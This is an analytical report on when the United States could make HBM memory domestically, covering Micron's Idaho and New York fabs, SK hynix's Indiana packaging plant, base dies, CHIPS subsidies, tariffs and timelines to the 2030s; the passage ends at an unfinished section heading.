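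Reports name two different places for Micron's HBM packaging plant. Tom's Hardware wrote in mid-2025 that Micron would add HBM assembly to its fab in Manassas, Virginia, once the Idaho fabs were making enough wafers, but in November 2025 it placed the plant in Idaho. Micron's June 2025 announcement mentioned the Virginia expansion and HBM packaging one after the other, as separate projects, which may be why they were confused. On its *U.S. expansion* web page, Micron promises "end-to-end advanced HBM packaging capabilities" but gives no location.

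Idaho looks more likely because the leading-edge wafers and the process engineers will be there, while Micron has dedicated Manassas to DDR4 and similar memory. Micron also plans a research centre in Boise, Micron Research Labs, that will study packaging among other subjects. It expects to break ground in 2027, but the centre is meant for research on technology more than ten years away and will not supply customers.

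As of early December 2026, Micron has not publicly announced a site or date for HBM packaging in the United States. The releases summarised in its *Latest News* (2026), which run from June to 19 November, include no such announcement. On the June call, Mehrotra named only Taiwan and Singapore as centres for HBM packaging. Micron's next results call is on 17 December.

Micron expects its Singapore plant to take 24 to 29 months from the start of construction to meaningful capacity. At that pace, a U.S. packaging plant started when ID2 is complete, at the end of 2028, would add meaningful capacity between the end of 2030 and spring 2031. At the pace of SK hynix in Indiana, mass production would start in spring 2032. If Micron instead started in January 2027, the same durations would give a date between January 2029 and June 2030, when ID1 should be at or near full output. Waiting for ID2 would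 therefore delay the plant by about two years. Micron may have meant that the plant would open soon after ID2, but then it would have to start construction within months.

Tom's Hardware expected the first American-made Micron HBM to be HBM5 or HBM6. HBM6, which Micron plans for 2030, fits these estimates better.

### SK hynix builds packaging first

SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said at the Indiana groundbreaking that the plant would deliver the first "Made in USA" HBM, but the DRAM in it will be made in Korea. *Why SK hynix's 'Made in USA' HBM starts in Korea* (Moon, 2026) quotes Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, on the reason: "The wafer is easy to move. The manufacturing ecosystem is not." SK hynix's Korean fabs have experienced engineers, equipment makers and materials suppliers around them, and a new fab elsewhere would need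 a costly ramp to match their yields. Kim Rok-ho, an analyst at Hana Securities, saw little economic reason yet to duplicate the Korean fabs in the United States.

The company's budgets are consistent with his view. In August 2026 it approved 35.2 trillion won for a DRAM fab at Yongin through 2031, six times the budget of the Indiana plant.

This explains why the wafers stay in Korea, but not why SK hynix would stack any of them in Indiana, since it also has packaging plants in Korea. The company says it wants to be close to its American customers. It plans a test line beside the production lines where customers and universities can build and check prototypes, according to *SK Hynix Begins $4B US Plant To Feed Insatiable AI Chip Demand* (Lilly, 2026). Being close to customers is a good reason to build a research facility in Indiana but a weaker one for mass production, because most of the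 finished stacks would go to Taiwan, where TSMC joins them to processors. Federal grants worth up to about 11 percent of the cost, state incentives and pressure from Washington to build probably did more to bring production to Indiana.

SK hynix may yet add wafer production. After the groundbreaking, Reuters reported that the company was considering leasing part of Intel's unfinished Ohio plant or forming a joint venture with Intel and large cloud companies. One source called the talks exploratory, and SK hynix had not decided what kind of memory it would make there, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix weighs Ohio factory lease amid investment, production push from Washington*. The Korean government, which treats chipmaking as a core national technology, would have to review any deal.

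Intel expects the Ohio site to come online between 2030 and 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix reportedly discussing US memory chip manufacturing with Intel*. SK hynix would then have to install DRAM tools and ramp up production, so volume output looks unlikely before 2032.

### Full lines, cheap flights and nearby engineers

A fab can earn money without a packaging plant next to it, because it can sell ordinary DRAM. An HBM packaging plant has few uses beyond HBM and stacked memory for large servers, and it earns nothing without wafers. A company that has no wafers in the United States must therefore import them, as SK hynix will, or wait until it makes them there, as Micron intends.

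How long Micron would have to wait depends on how many wafers it takes to fill a packaging line. The Indiana plant needs 25,000 a month, assuming it handles 300,000 a year. If ID1 reaches 60,000 wafers a month, as in the earlier example, and Micron uses a fifth of them for HBM, the fab will supply 12,000 a month, about half of what a plant that size needs. A second fab of the same size would raise the supply to 24,000, nearly enough to fill the plant. This matches Micron's stated condition well, although the company has published none of these figures.

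A packaging line is expensive to run half empty. If $4 billion of buildings and tools is depreciated over eight years, the charge is $500 million a year. That is $53 a stack if the Indiana plant makes all 9.4 million 12-layer stacks it could, and $106 at half that volume. HBM stacks sell for hundreds of dollars, so the extra $53 matters, particularly in a glut.

But Micron does not strictly need to wait, since it could build a smaller line, give HBM two-fifths of ID1's wafers, or fly in wafers from Hiroshima and Taichung. A better explanation for the delay may be that Micron is already adding HBM packaging capacity in Singapore, and an American line would compete with the capacity there for the same wafers.

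Flying wafers costs very little. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams, so a year's supply for Indiana weighs 38 tonnes. Boxes and padding might raise the weight to half a kilogram a wafer, or 150 tonnes a year, slightly more than one large cargo jet can carry. At $10 a kilogram, freight would cost $5 a wafer, or 16 cents for each of the roughly 31 working 12-layer stacks that a wafer yields. The flight takes about a day of a five-month process. TSMC has already sent AI processor wafers in the other direction, from Arizona to Taiwan, for packaging.

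Cheap freight weakens the case for putting a fab and a packaging plant in the same country. The remaining benefit is that their engineers are close to each other. The wafer fab makes the vertical wires in each die, but a badly filled wire may go unnoticed until the packaging plant grinds the wafer thin or tests the finished stack. If the two plants are in Korea and Indiana, the engineers who find the fault and those who can correct it work in time zones 13 or 14 hours apart. SK hynix can limit the damage by reproducing the fault on its Korean packaging lines, which will use the same wafers.

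Micron will have the reverse problem. Until it has an American packaging plant, it will have to fly any HBM5 dies it makes in Boise on the 1δ node to Taiwan or Singapore for stacking. The engineers who develop the node will be close to the fab but an ocean away from the stacking line. Micron has experience with this separation, since it already develops DRAM in Boise and packages HBM in Taiwan.

### Joining the stack to a processor

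An HBM stack must be joined to a processor before it can be used. In the usual method, which TSMC calls CoWoS, thousands of solder bumps connect the processor and each stack to the interposer, a slab of wiring beneath them. The assembly then goes on a larger substrate that fits a circuit board. The parts expand by different amounts as they heat up, which strains the joints, and one bad stack can ruin a package that also holds a costly processor and seven good stacks. If 99.5 percent of stacks survive the process, about 96 percent of eight-stack packages will have no bad stack.

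TSMC's capacity for this work was effectively sold out through 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to build first U.S. packaging plant for HBM*, which also reported that neither TSMC nor Intel offered high-volume packaging of this kind in the United States. Several American lines are in preparation:

- **TSMC, Arizona.** Tom's Hardware reported a target of late 2027 for completing the line. That looks ambitious, because TSMC was still applying for permits to start building its first packaging plant there in January 2026. TSMC will use most of the capacity for its own Arizona wafers.
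- **Amkor, Arizona.** Amkor, an American company that packages chips for others, broke ground in Peoria, near Phoenix, in October 2025. It planned then to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. TSMC agreed in 2024 to buy packaging from Amkor in Arizona.
- **Intel, New Mexico.** Intel already does advanced packaging at Rio Rancho, mainly for its own chips.
- **Samsung.** Samsung was reportedly evaluating an American line that could serve Tesla and AMD.

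Tom's Hardware also described SK hynix's Indiana plant as an accelerator packaging line, which would mount HBM on interposers alongside customers' processors and so compete with TSMC. It gave a 2028 start date, which SK hynix has since abandoned. More recent accounts from Moon and Lilly mention only the stacking, packaging and testing of HBM. Unless SK hynix confirms the larger plan, its Indiana stacks will have to be sent elsewhere to be mounted with processors.

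To take all of Indiana's stacks, the Arizona lines would have to process more than 6,000 interposer wafers a month. Indiana could supply enough stacks for 1.2 million accelerators a year, which would need some 75,000 interposer wafers if about 16 large packages fit on each. Any Indiana stack that Arizona couldn't take would cross the Pacific three times before it reached an American data centre, first as a Korean wafer, then as a finished stack on its way to Taiwan, and finally inside an accelerator.

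A newer design could make separate HBM packaging plants less useful. Micron's vertical HBM, announced in October 2026, sits directly on top of the processor, which would make HBM packaging much harder to separate from accelerator packaging. The company joining the two would need the memory dies in the same plant, or at least a supplier very close by. Micron expects to sell ordinary HBM as well, placed around the edges of the same processors, according to Asianet Newsable. The Indiana plant would so keep some of its market even if the new design succeeded.

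### Where base dies come from

Base dies also come from Asia. Micron makes its own for HBM4 but will switch to TSMC, which already supplies SK hynix, for HBM4E. Tom's Hardware reported that Micron's future standard and custom HBM will both use advanced foundry processes, partly because customers want to move some processor functions into the base die. All three HBM makers will then depend on a logic foundry, two of them on TSMC.

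No company has announced production of HBM base dies in the United States, though it would take only a small part of a large logic fab's capacity. Each 12-layer stack uses one base die and 12 DRAM dies. If the two kinds of die are about the same size, Indiana's 300,000 DRAM wafers a year would need about 25,000 wafers of base dies, or roughly 2,100 a month. TSMC already makes chips in Arizona on a 4-nanometre process, so the main obstacles would be cost and the need to requalify the part. Because so few wafers are needed, base dies are also easy to stockpile.

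### Year by year, 2026 to 2033

In the table, "starting" means that a plant begins supplying customers during the year, and "yes" means that it could supply them in volume for most of the year. The dates are based on company announcements, and the fab dates also include the lag between first wafers and volume supply. The table excludes Intel's packaging of its own chips.

| Year | DRAM wafers for HBM | Base dies | HBM packaging | Accelerator packaging | Wafers and HBM packaging from one maker |
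|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | No | None announced | No | No | No |
| 2027 | First wafers only (ID1) | None announced | No | No | No |
| 2028 | Starting (ID1) | None announced | No | Starting (Amkor, TSMC) | No |
| 2029 | Yes (ID1) | None announced | Starting (Indiana) | Yes | No |
| 2030 | Yes (ID1, ID2) | None announced | Yes (Indiana) | Yes | No |
| 2031 | Yes (Clay starting) | None announced | Yes (Indiana) | Yes | No announced date |
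| 2032 | Yes | None announced | Yes (Indiana) | Yes | No announced date |
| 2033 | Yes | None announced | Yes (Indiana) | Yes | No announced date |

Three of the four stages could run in the United States from 2030, but the last column shows that the DRAM wafers would be Micron's and the HBM packaging plant would be SK hynix's. A maker designs its DRAM dies, base die and bonding method together, so SK hynix could not simply stack Micron's dies in Indiana, even if both competitors wanted it to. The first stack with both American wafers and American packaging therefore depends on Micron's packaging plant, which has no date, or on a wafer fab that SK hynix has not yet decided to build.

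The "yes" entries for wafers mean only that Micron could use its US wafers for HBM. ID1 will be able to make HBM dies from about 2028, but Micron may prefer to sell the fab's output as ordinary DRAM and keep using Asian wafers for HBM. The dates for accelerator packaging are the least certain in the table because TSMC and Amkor have not yet opened the plants. A one-year delay would move the first full year of volume to 2030.

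### Korean wafers in Indiana, Idaho wafers in Singapore

Whether a stack counts as domestic depends on why it is being classified. Customs origin usually depends on the last major production step, which American rulings have generally taken to be chip assembly. Under those rulings, a stack assembled in Indiana would be American and one assembled in Singapore would be Singaporean, wherever the wafers were made. In April 2025, China's semiconductor industry association told importers to declare the location of the wafer fab as a chip's origin. Under that rule, the Indiana stack would be foreign and the Singapore stack would be American.

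Security of supply is better judged by what would happen if the foreign step stopped. If Korean wafers stopped arriving, the Indiana plant would use up its stock and then stand idle. SK hynix could hold a larger stock, since wafers take up little space, but a year's supply would represent about $4.7 billion of sales at $500 a stack. The stock would also lose value quickly, because a new HBM generation comes out every year. Replacing the Korean wafers would require a new DRAM fab, which at ID1's pace takes 51 to 63 months from first concrete to volume supply.

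If Micron's Singapore plant stopped instead, Micron would still have the Idaho wafers. It could send them to its packaging lines in Taiwan, or build an American line in 24 to 41 months if it matched the Singapore or Indiana schedule. In the meantime it could sell the Idaho fab's output as ordinary DRAM. By this test, a wafer made in Idaho and stacked in Singapore is closer to a domestic product than one made in Korea and stacked in Indiana, although the Singapore-stacked product would be labeled foreign.

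A blockade of Taiwan would be a harder case for both, because most accelerator packaging is there. SK hynix would also lose its supply of base dies, as would Micron from HBM4E on. Stockpiled base dies could make up part of the shortfall, but finished HBM stacks would pile up unless the Arizona lines had the capacity to package them.

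## How far money and policy can shorten the schedule

Lead times depend partly on choices. Micron slowed ID1 during the memory slump, and SK hynix let 24 months pass between announcing its Indiana plant and driving the first piles. Companies might build much faster if they and the government treated American memory as urgent. The year 2026 is a good test of this because memory makers have record profits, customers are paying deposits, and Washington is offering subsidies and threatening tariffs.

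Most of these measures affect the period before construction, when a company decides whether, where and when to build. They do much less to shorten the years between the first concrete pour and volume supply.

| Lever | Stage it can shorten | Likely gain | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher spending | Tool delivery, building of later fabs | About three months on projects under way | New dates for ID1 and Tongluo |
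| Long customer contracts | Hesitation before building and equipping | Up to a year, if the market slumps | ID1's delay after 2022 |
| Buying an existing building | Foundations, shell and cleanroom | Three to four years | Tongluo |
| Grants and tax credits | The decision to build | Up to a year, less any time spent waiting for the money | ID1 |
| Exemption from federal review | Permits | Little so far | ID1 and Clay |
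| Tariffs | The decision to build | None yet for DRAM fabs | Korean companies' plans |

The gains overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. Micron's plan for ID2 gives a better estimate, because ID2 has a rich owner, customers under contract, a tax credit and a ready site. Micron expects ID2's first wafers three to four years after its announcement, and volume supply should follow 6 to 18 months later, as at ID1. A fab announced in January 2027 under the same conditions would reach volume supply between mid-2030 and mid-2032. At ID1's pace, it would do so between May 2032 and May 2033. Favourable conditions therefore save roughly one to two years, provided ID2 keeps to its schedule.

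### What Micron's money buys

Micron's spending plan for fiscal 2027, which began in September 2026, grew by more than $15 billion in six months. In March, Micron expected to spend over $25 billion in fiscal 2026 and at least $10 billion more than that in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). In June, it said it would spend more than $10 billion in every quarter of fiscal 2027. By the end of September, it projected about $25 billion for the first half and more for the second, Asianet Newsable reported. That makes over $50 billion for the year, compared with $27.4 billion in fiscal 2026, after subtracting expected government incentives.

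If construction takes nearly half of the fiscal 2027 total, as Micron expects, the company will spend almost $25 billion on buildings that year. Most of the extra construction money is for cleanrooms that open in late 2028 or after, so money committed in September 2026 will not add cleanroom space for at least two years, and wafers will take longer. ID1's mid-2027 date has not changed since December 2025.

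On projects already under way, money has shortened schedules by about three months at a time. Micron moved up ID1's first wafers by about three months in late 2025, and Tongluo's first shipments by a quarter in June 2026. ID2 may have gained more. According to MarketBeat's summary of Murphy's remarks on 1 December, ID2 will come online in mid-2028, about half a year before the date Micron had given for the fab's first wafers. He may have meant the cleanroom, or the summary may be wrong. Micron's results call on 17 December should make this clearer.

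Micron has ample cash. In the quarter that ended on 3 September, it generated $33 billion after capital spending, more than it invested in the whole fiscal year. It plans to return its spare cash to shareholders over time and has authority to buy back $35 billion of its shares. The buybacks resume on 9 December, two years after Micron signed its CHIPS agreements. With a gross margin of 87 percent, Micron would have a strong reason to spend another $10 billion if doing so would produce wafers sooner.

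Micron might also be holding back deliberately, since memory makers profit from scarcity and fear a glut. Mehrotra promised investors in June that the company would stay "disciplined" and adjust its supply plans to the market. But he also listed physical limits on new fabs, and Micron would risk losing customers to Samsung and SK hynix if it built slowly while they expanded. The buybacks show that Micron has plenty of money, but they are weaker evidence that spending more would no longer shorten the schedule much.

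In July 2026 Micron raised its American investment plan from about $200 billion to $250 billion through 2035, but the first wafers at Clay are still due in 2030. According to *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion* (James, 2026), the company also put $500 million into GlobalWafers, whose plant in Sherman, Texas, is the only American maker of blank 300-millimetre wafers. The investment and a ten-year supply deal together met the conditions that GlobalWafers' chief executive had set for expanding the plant. This will not make a fab open sooner, but it reduces the need to import the blank wafers that every DRAM fab uses.

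### Contracts that outlast a slump

Spending on a fab during a boom doesn't help if the owner stops when prices fall, as Micron did in 2023. Micron's new customer agreements are meant to prevent a repeat. They are take-or-pay contracts, which oblige customers to pay for the agreed volume even if they no longer want the chips. Micron had signed 26 by the end of September, up from 16 in June, and a few run to 2031. Customers had already committed to more than 75 percent of Micron's 2027 output, according to 鲍 in *美光电话会*.

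Micron's largest contracts keep prices between a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling for existing products is roughly the market price in the second quarter of 2026, though later contracts have higher ceilings. Fortune (2026) reported that the floor would give Micron a higher gross margin than its best quarter in any earlier cycle, which was in the low 60s percent. Customers' deposits and other financial commitments rose from $22 billion in June to $32 billion in September (Rooprai, *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*). Micron returns the deposits later in the contract.

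Micron put its contracted revenue at about $150 billion, counting only minimum volumes at minimum prices. That is about $35 billion a year through the end of 2030, close to the company's total sales of $37.4 billion in fiscal 2025, then a record. But it is well below the $50 billion or more that Micron plans to invest in fiscal 2027. In a severe slump, Micron would probably cut its tool orders again, though less sharply than in 2023.

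The contracts also suit Idaho better than New York. Mehrotra said that earlier agreements often covered a single year, which is little help in planning a fab that takes more than four years to reach volume supply. A contract to the end of 2030 covers the ramp of both Idaho fabs, but Clay will have only just produced its first wafers by then.

The slump and the wait for subsidies accounted for roughly 8 to 12 months of ID1's two-year delay. Contracts could save a fab caught in a similar slump about that much time at most. They save little in a boom, when companies already want to build. No memory maker has yet gone through a downturn with contracts like these, so whether they would hold up in one is untested.

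### Buying a building that already exists

Micron's fastest new DRAM capacity comes from a building that another company had finished. In January 2026 it agreed to pay the chipmaker Powerchip (PSMC) $1.8 billion for a fab at Tongluo, Taiwan, including the land, buildings and cleanroom but no production tools (Evertiq, *Micron’s PSMC acquisition could support DRAM supply from 2027*, 2026). Micron (2026) took ownership on 15 March and began refitting about 300,000 square feet of cleanroom. It first expected meaningful shipments in the fiscal year starting in September 2027, then moved the date to the middle of that year.

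The refit will thus take about 15 months from purchase to volume shipments. ID1 needs 51 to 63 months from first concrete to volume supply, so the existing building saves Micron three to four years. Evertiq cited a TrendForce estimate that the capacity of Tongluo's first phase in the second half of 2027 will equal more than 10 percent of Micron's worldwide capacity at the end of 2026.

The cleanroom is only part of the explanation. Tongluo is 15 miles from Micron's complex in Taichung, so experienced engineers can drive over, and TrendForce expected Micron to install some tools it already owned. The existing building may limit what Micron can make there. On the June call Mehrotra said that a second cleanroom, which Micron had just begun to build at the site, would support EUV machines, but he did not say this about the first. If the first cleanroom cannot support them, Micron will have to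 use it for nodes such as 1β, which it uses for HBM4, and make 1γ and 1δ chips in other fabs. The second cleanroom will take the usual time to build.

Buying an existing fab requires a seller with a suitable empty one, and the United States has few candidates. The closest candidate is Intel's unfinished site in Ohio, which will not come online before 2030. The best shortcut is therefore available in Asia, but using it at Tongluo, Taiwan, puts more of Micron's supply in the place most exposed to a blockade.

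Companies could shorten the schedule by finishing cleanrooms before they need them. Under the ramp assumptions used earlier for ID1, a fab passes a quarter of its planned output about 20 months after the first tool arrives. An owner with an empty American cleanroom could therefore respond to a shortage in under two years instead of four or five. Part of Micron's construction spending serves this purpose, since Murphy described buildings that the company can equip later. Such buildings would sit idle until needed, and the first will not be ready before late 2028.

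### Grants and the investment tax credit

The CHIPS Act offers two kinds of subsidy, which affect schedules differently. One kind is grants, which go to projects the Commerce Department selects. Micron was awarded up to $6.4 billion and SK hynix up to $458 million. Samsung can receive up to $4.745 billion for logic chip plants in central Texas, according to Al Bayan's *«سامسونغ» تخصّص مصنع تكساس الجديد لرقائق «إيه إم دي» و«إنفيديا»*. That is about 13 percent of the more than $37 billion Samsung plans to invest there.

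Grants are slow to arrive. President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, and Micron signed its final agreements 28 months later, in December 2024, when ID1 had already been under construction for 14 months. Waiting for the money may have delayed ID1's start, so a grant can slow a project even as it makes the project affordable. Grants also matter less to Micron than they did in 2023, when the company was losing money. Its entire award now equals about a fifth of the cash it generated in one recent quarter after capital spending.

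A company that builds a qualifying chip plant can claim the investment tax credit for part of what it spends on the building and tools, without being selected or waiting for an award. The credit was 25 percent of that spending until a July 2025 tax law raised it to 35 percent for property that enters service from 2026 on. The CHIPS Act limits the credit to projects that begin construction by 31 December 2026, and the 2025 law left that deadline unchanged.

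The credit is large enough to change a company's decision about where and when to build. If a fab would cost $10 billion in Asia and 30 percent more in the United States, the credit would cut the American cost from $13 billion to $8.45 billion, which is less than the Asian cost before subsidies. The real advantage is smaller, because Korea and other countries also give tax breaks and an American fab costs more to run. Unless Congress extends the deadline, a company that starts the same fab in January 2027 would pay the full $13 billion.

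This gives companies a strong reason to start before the end of 2026 and a weaker one to finish early. Treasury rules count either significant physical work or spending 5 percent of the project's cost as a start, as long as work then continues. Micron has met the deadline for ID2 and the first Clay fab. The second Clay fab, which Micron plans to begin in late 2030, would miss the deadline unless the company can count the two Clay fabs as one project.

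The tax deadline's effect on construction schedules is hard to separate from that of the chip boom. In July, Samsung promised to break ground on a second fab in Texas by the end of the year, citing demand for advanced chips (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor*). The tax deadline, which falls on the last day of the year, probably helped, though Samsung's customers may have mattered more.

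### Exemptions from federal review

In October 2024 the Building Chips in America Act exempted many CHIPS projects from the environmental review that a federal subsidy would otherwise have triggered. A project qualifies if construction began by the end of 2024, if it receives only loans, or if its grant covers no more than 10 percent of its cost.

For memory plants, the exemption has changed little. ID1 met the first condition, but Micron had poured its foundations a year before the law passed, so the review was not holding up the work. At Clay, the state issued its permits only four days before the Commerce Department gave its approval, so dropping the department's part alone would have saved little time. SK hynix's grant is slightly above the 10 percent limit, and the long dispute in West Lafayette was over local zoning, which a federal exemption would not affect.

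State and local reform could save more of the 30 months that review and permits took at Clay. A company that builds on industrial land it already owns avoids much of the process without any change in the law.

### Tariffs and the Taiwan quota

Tariffs influence the decision to build in the United States by making imports more expensive. The main model is the agreement Washington reached with Taiwan in early 2026. A Taiwanese company that builds a plant in the United States may import chips tariff-free up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity during construction, and up to 1.5 times once it is complete, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The Trump administration is preparing a second round of semiconductor tariffs and is expected to apply the same formula to Korea.

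For a fab designed for 60,000 wafers a month, the quota would cover 150,000 imported wafers a month during construction and 90,000 afterwards. The fab's own 60,000 would then bring the tariff-free total back to 150,000. Finishing the plant would therefore replace some imports with chips that cost more to make, without increasing the volume the company can sell in America duty-free. The formula gives a company a reason to start a plant but also a mild reason to finish it slowly, unless the government limits how long construction may last. It is also unclear how a packaging plant such as SK hynix's in Indiana would count.

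The US Trade Representative has separately proposed duties on Korean goods generally under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The duties would bring the total rate to 15 percent, the ceiling Seoul obtained in 2025 in return for promising to invest $350 billion in the United States. The rate could rise to 25 percent if the agency judges Korea's commitments unsatisfactory. The limit proposed for Japan and the European Union is 20 percent.

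Tariff threats have gone further. Early in 2026, President Trump warned memory makers without American plants that they could face tariffs of up to 100 percent. Lee reported that in early December, after a TSMC groundbreaking in Arizona, Trump spoke of tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry.

### Washington's case and Korea's reply

The US government argues that Korean state support has produced more memory capacity than the market would build. The trade agency cited tax breaks, government help with power and water, and a plan launched in 2021 that combined this support with 510 trillion won of private investment. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, it warned that the resulting surplus would lower prices and keep out new competitors. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the projects announced in Korea in the summer of 2026 were "not responding to actual demand". The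 agency is also concerned about depending on one country for memory.

The largest of those projects is a new cluster in southwestern Korea. Samsung and SK hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $300 billion) to build four fabs between them, according to The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*. President Lee Jae Myung defended the government's role, saying that competition between companies had become competition between nations. His trade ministry denies that Korea has structural overcapacity.

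Greer's remark is hard to reconcile with the market in 2026, when every large memory maker was short of supply and Micron expected supply to be even tighter over the next two years. The agency's warning about a later glut is more plausible, because the new fabs will take years to open and demand could fall before then. The cluster will also be slow to build. The government intends to use land at Gwangju Air Base once the military has moved out, and the Yongin site took six years to go from announcement to construction.

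Korea replies that moving production would raise costs. Memory makers keep prices down by building many fabs close together, so a move would mean paying for new infrastructure and more expensive labour. American companies would then pay more for servers and data centres. Korean officials also object that Washington's demands come on top of an investment package already under discussion, and that chips are a strategic industry for Korea as well.

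Memory fabs gain economies of scale from being clustered, but the clusters need not be in Korea. Micron is building its own in Idaho and New York because it expects the same economies. SK hynix or Samsung would be reluctant to build one isolated DRAM fab in America because it would lack them.

The effect of a tariff on data-centre costs depends on its rate. If an HBM stack sells for $500, a 25 percent duty on eight stacks adds $1,000 to an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars. A 100 percent duty adds $4,000, and duties on ordinary server memory would add more. Most HBM goes to Taiwan before it reaches the United States, so a tariff would have to cover the memory inside finished accelerators and servers to have much effect.

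So far the pressure has not produced a Korean DRAM fab in America. At the concrete pour in Clay in July 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged Samsung and SK hynix to build in the United States. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US*, pointed out that neither company's American project includes a DRAM or NAND fab. Their large commitments at home leave them little need for one. SK hynix's exploratory talks about Ohio may be a response to the threats.

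Long construction times also weaken the tariff threats. Trump wants 40 percent of the world's chips made in the United States by the end of his term in January 2029. A DRAM fab started in December 2026 at ID2's planned pace would produce its first wafers between April and December 2029. Samsung and SK hynix could reasonably wait to see whether the next president keeps the tariffs before committing to a plant that will run for decades.

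### Solidigm's cancelled fabs

American export controls can also hinder efforts to build fabs in the United States. SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm planned to invest about $45 billion in two NAND flash fabs in Marcy, New York. SK hynix wanted to expand its NAND plant in Dalian, China, and use part of the revenue to pay for the American project. The expansion needed more American-made equipment, but Washington has not granted the export licences. Solidigm then scrapped the New York fabs, according to Lee.

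The US government wanted more memory production at home and less advanced production in China, and in this case pursuing the second aim set back the first. But finance probably doesn't fully explain the cancellation. The $45 billion is about one and a half times what SK hynix earned in the first quarter of 2026, so the parent company could have paid for the fabs over several years without Dalian. It chose not to, perhaps because it saw better uses for the money in Korea. The cancellation may also be a bargaining move while the licences are pending.

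The fabs would not have made HBM, so losing them does not change when the first HBM stack will be made in the United States. But it removes the only large Korean plan to make memory wafers there, and it gives other foreign firms a reason to worry that Washington's China policy could disrupt their American investments.

### Samsung's plans in Texas

Samsung's complex in Taylor, Texas, is a foundry, which makes logic chips to other firms' designs, and the company is building no memory fab in the state. But the second fab at Taylor may supply one part of an HBM stack, the base die. A Korean press report in November said Samsung would make base dies there for AMD and Nvidia, with AMD taking most of the output. Samsung has not confirmed orders from either customer, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung to reportedly make AMD, Nvidia HBM base dies*.

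The claim about volume looks doubtful. Each wafer of base dies serves about twelve wafers of DRAM, so 20,000 base-die wafers a month, a modest rate for a fab of this size, would serve 240,000 wafers of DRAM. That is nearly ten times what SK hynix's Indiana plant is likely to package. AMD's orders probably also include processors.

If the report is right about the product, the United States would gain a source of base dies around 2030. Samsung would still make the DRAM dies and package its HBM in Korea, so it would have to ship the Texas dies there for stacking. In 2024 the Commerce Department said Samsung's Texas plans included an advanced packaging plant, but according to more recent reports, the company was still evaluating an American packaging line.

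The second Taylor fab also has almost every advantage that money and policy can give. Its site is beside an existing fab, Samsung has a federal grant for the complex, and customers have reportedly booked the fab's whole output before construction. Even so, The News International's *Samsung targets second Texas plant to produce HBM base dies* put the start of construction in November 2026, the arrival of tools around February 2029 and mass production in 2030. On that schedule, the first tools arrive about 27 months after construction starts, and mass production begins after 38 to 49 months.

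## How long AI compute will depend on foreign memory

Money and favourable policy can bring a new fab's supply forward by one or two years, but American AI computers will still run on imported HBM at the start of the 2030s. How long they do so after that depends on how much domestic memory is considered enough. Supplying the armed forces would take a small fraction of one fab, while equipping every American AI data centre would take about as many fabs as Micron plans to build in the United States by the end of the 2030s.

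### Four levels of self-sufficiency

A dependence window is the period in which the United States could not equip its AI computers without foreign-made memory. It ends at a different time for each of four levels of supply.

| Level | Test | Size of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Some domestic output | A maker sells HBM in volume after making the wafers and stacking the dies in the United States | One fab and one packaging line |
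| Enough for defence | Military and intelligence agencies can buy all their HBM from such plants | About 1,100 wafers a month |
| Enough for US AI demand | Such plants could equip every AI data centre in the country | About 330,000 wafers a month in 2027 |
| Independence in tools and materials | The plants could run and expand without foreign machines, silicon or chemicals | A new tool industry, including EUV lithography |

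SK hynix's Indiana plant fails the first test because its wafers will come from Korea. If it counted, that period would end in the third quarter of 2029.

For ordinary memory, the armed forces are already close to the second level because of Micron's Manassas fab. Their need for HBM is harder to estimate. If they bought 50,000 accelerators a year with eight stacks each, they would need 400,000 stacks. At 31 working stacks per wafer, the yield assumed earlier for Indiana, that would take about 13,000 wafers a year, less than 2 percent of the output of a fab that starts 60,000 wafers a month.

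Data centres in the United States would need about 330,000 HBM wafers a month in 2027 if they received 60 percent of the AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Industry estimates put Samsung's HBM output at about 250,000 wafers a month in 2027, up from 180,000 in 2026, according to 卜 in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%*. UBS expects Samsung to ship 41 percent of HBM bits in 2027, which implies about 610,000 wafers a month for the whole industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the four companies took over 90 percent of the HBM supply by value in 2025. The 60 percent share is an assumption, and each ten-point change in it changes the result by about 55,000 wafers a month.

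### Five premises

The argument that US AI compute will depend on foreign memory into the 2030s has five premises:

1. HBM needs DRAM wafers from a recent node.
2. American fabs will supply such wafers in volume only from 2028.
3. American plants will stack HBM in volume only from 2029 or later.
4. Demand for HBM will keep growing.
5. American plants will import many of their machines and materials.

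Some AI chips do without HBM and so need no HBM wafers. Groq and Cerebras, two American chip designers, keep most of the data on the processor itself, but this kind of memory takes up a lot of silicon. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so it would take about 870 such chips to hold a model with 200 gigabytes of parameters. A single accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks could hold the same model. Epoch AI leaves Groq and Cerebras out of its estimates of HBM shipments because they are small.

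HBM dies don't have to be made on the newest node, so the Manassas fab could in principle make them. In an emergency, that might be the quickest way to supply the military, which can use an older part. But the fab would have to divert wafers from the DDR4 it makes for weapons and cars, and somebody would still have to stack the dies.

The 2028 date for wafers could be too early or too late. Micron has strong reasons to hurry, yet in the autumn it still expected ID1's first wafers in mid-2027, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). A slow yield ramp on the new 1δ node could push volume supply into 2029. Either way, the date of the first all-American stack would not change much, because stacking will probably come later than the wafers.

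A packaging line that Micron started in January 2027 would add meaningful capacity only from early 2029 at best. Intel offers a faster route, since it already bonds dies together in New Mexico and could in theory stack Micron's. But the two companies have announced no such deal, and Intel's line would still need new bonding machines and customers' approval. Volume supply before 2029 would require almost every step to go as planned, even by this route.

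### Whether demand keeps growing

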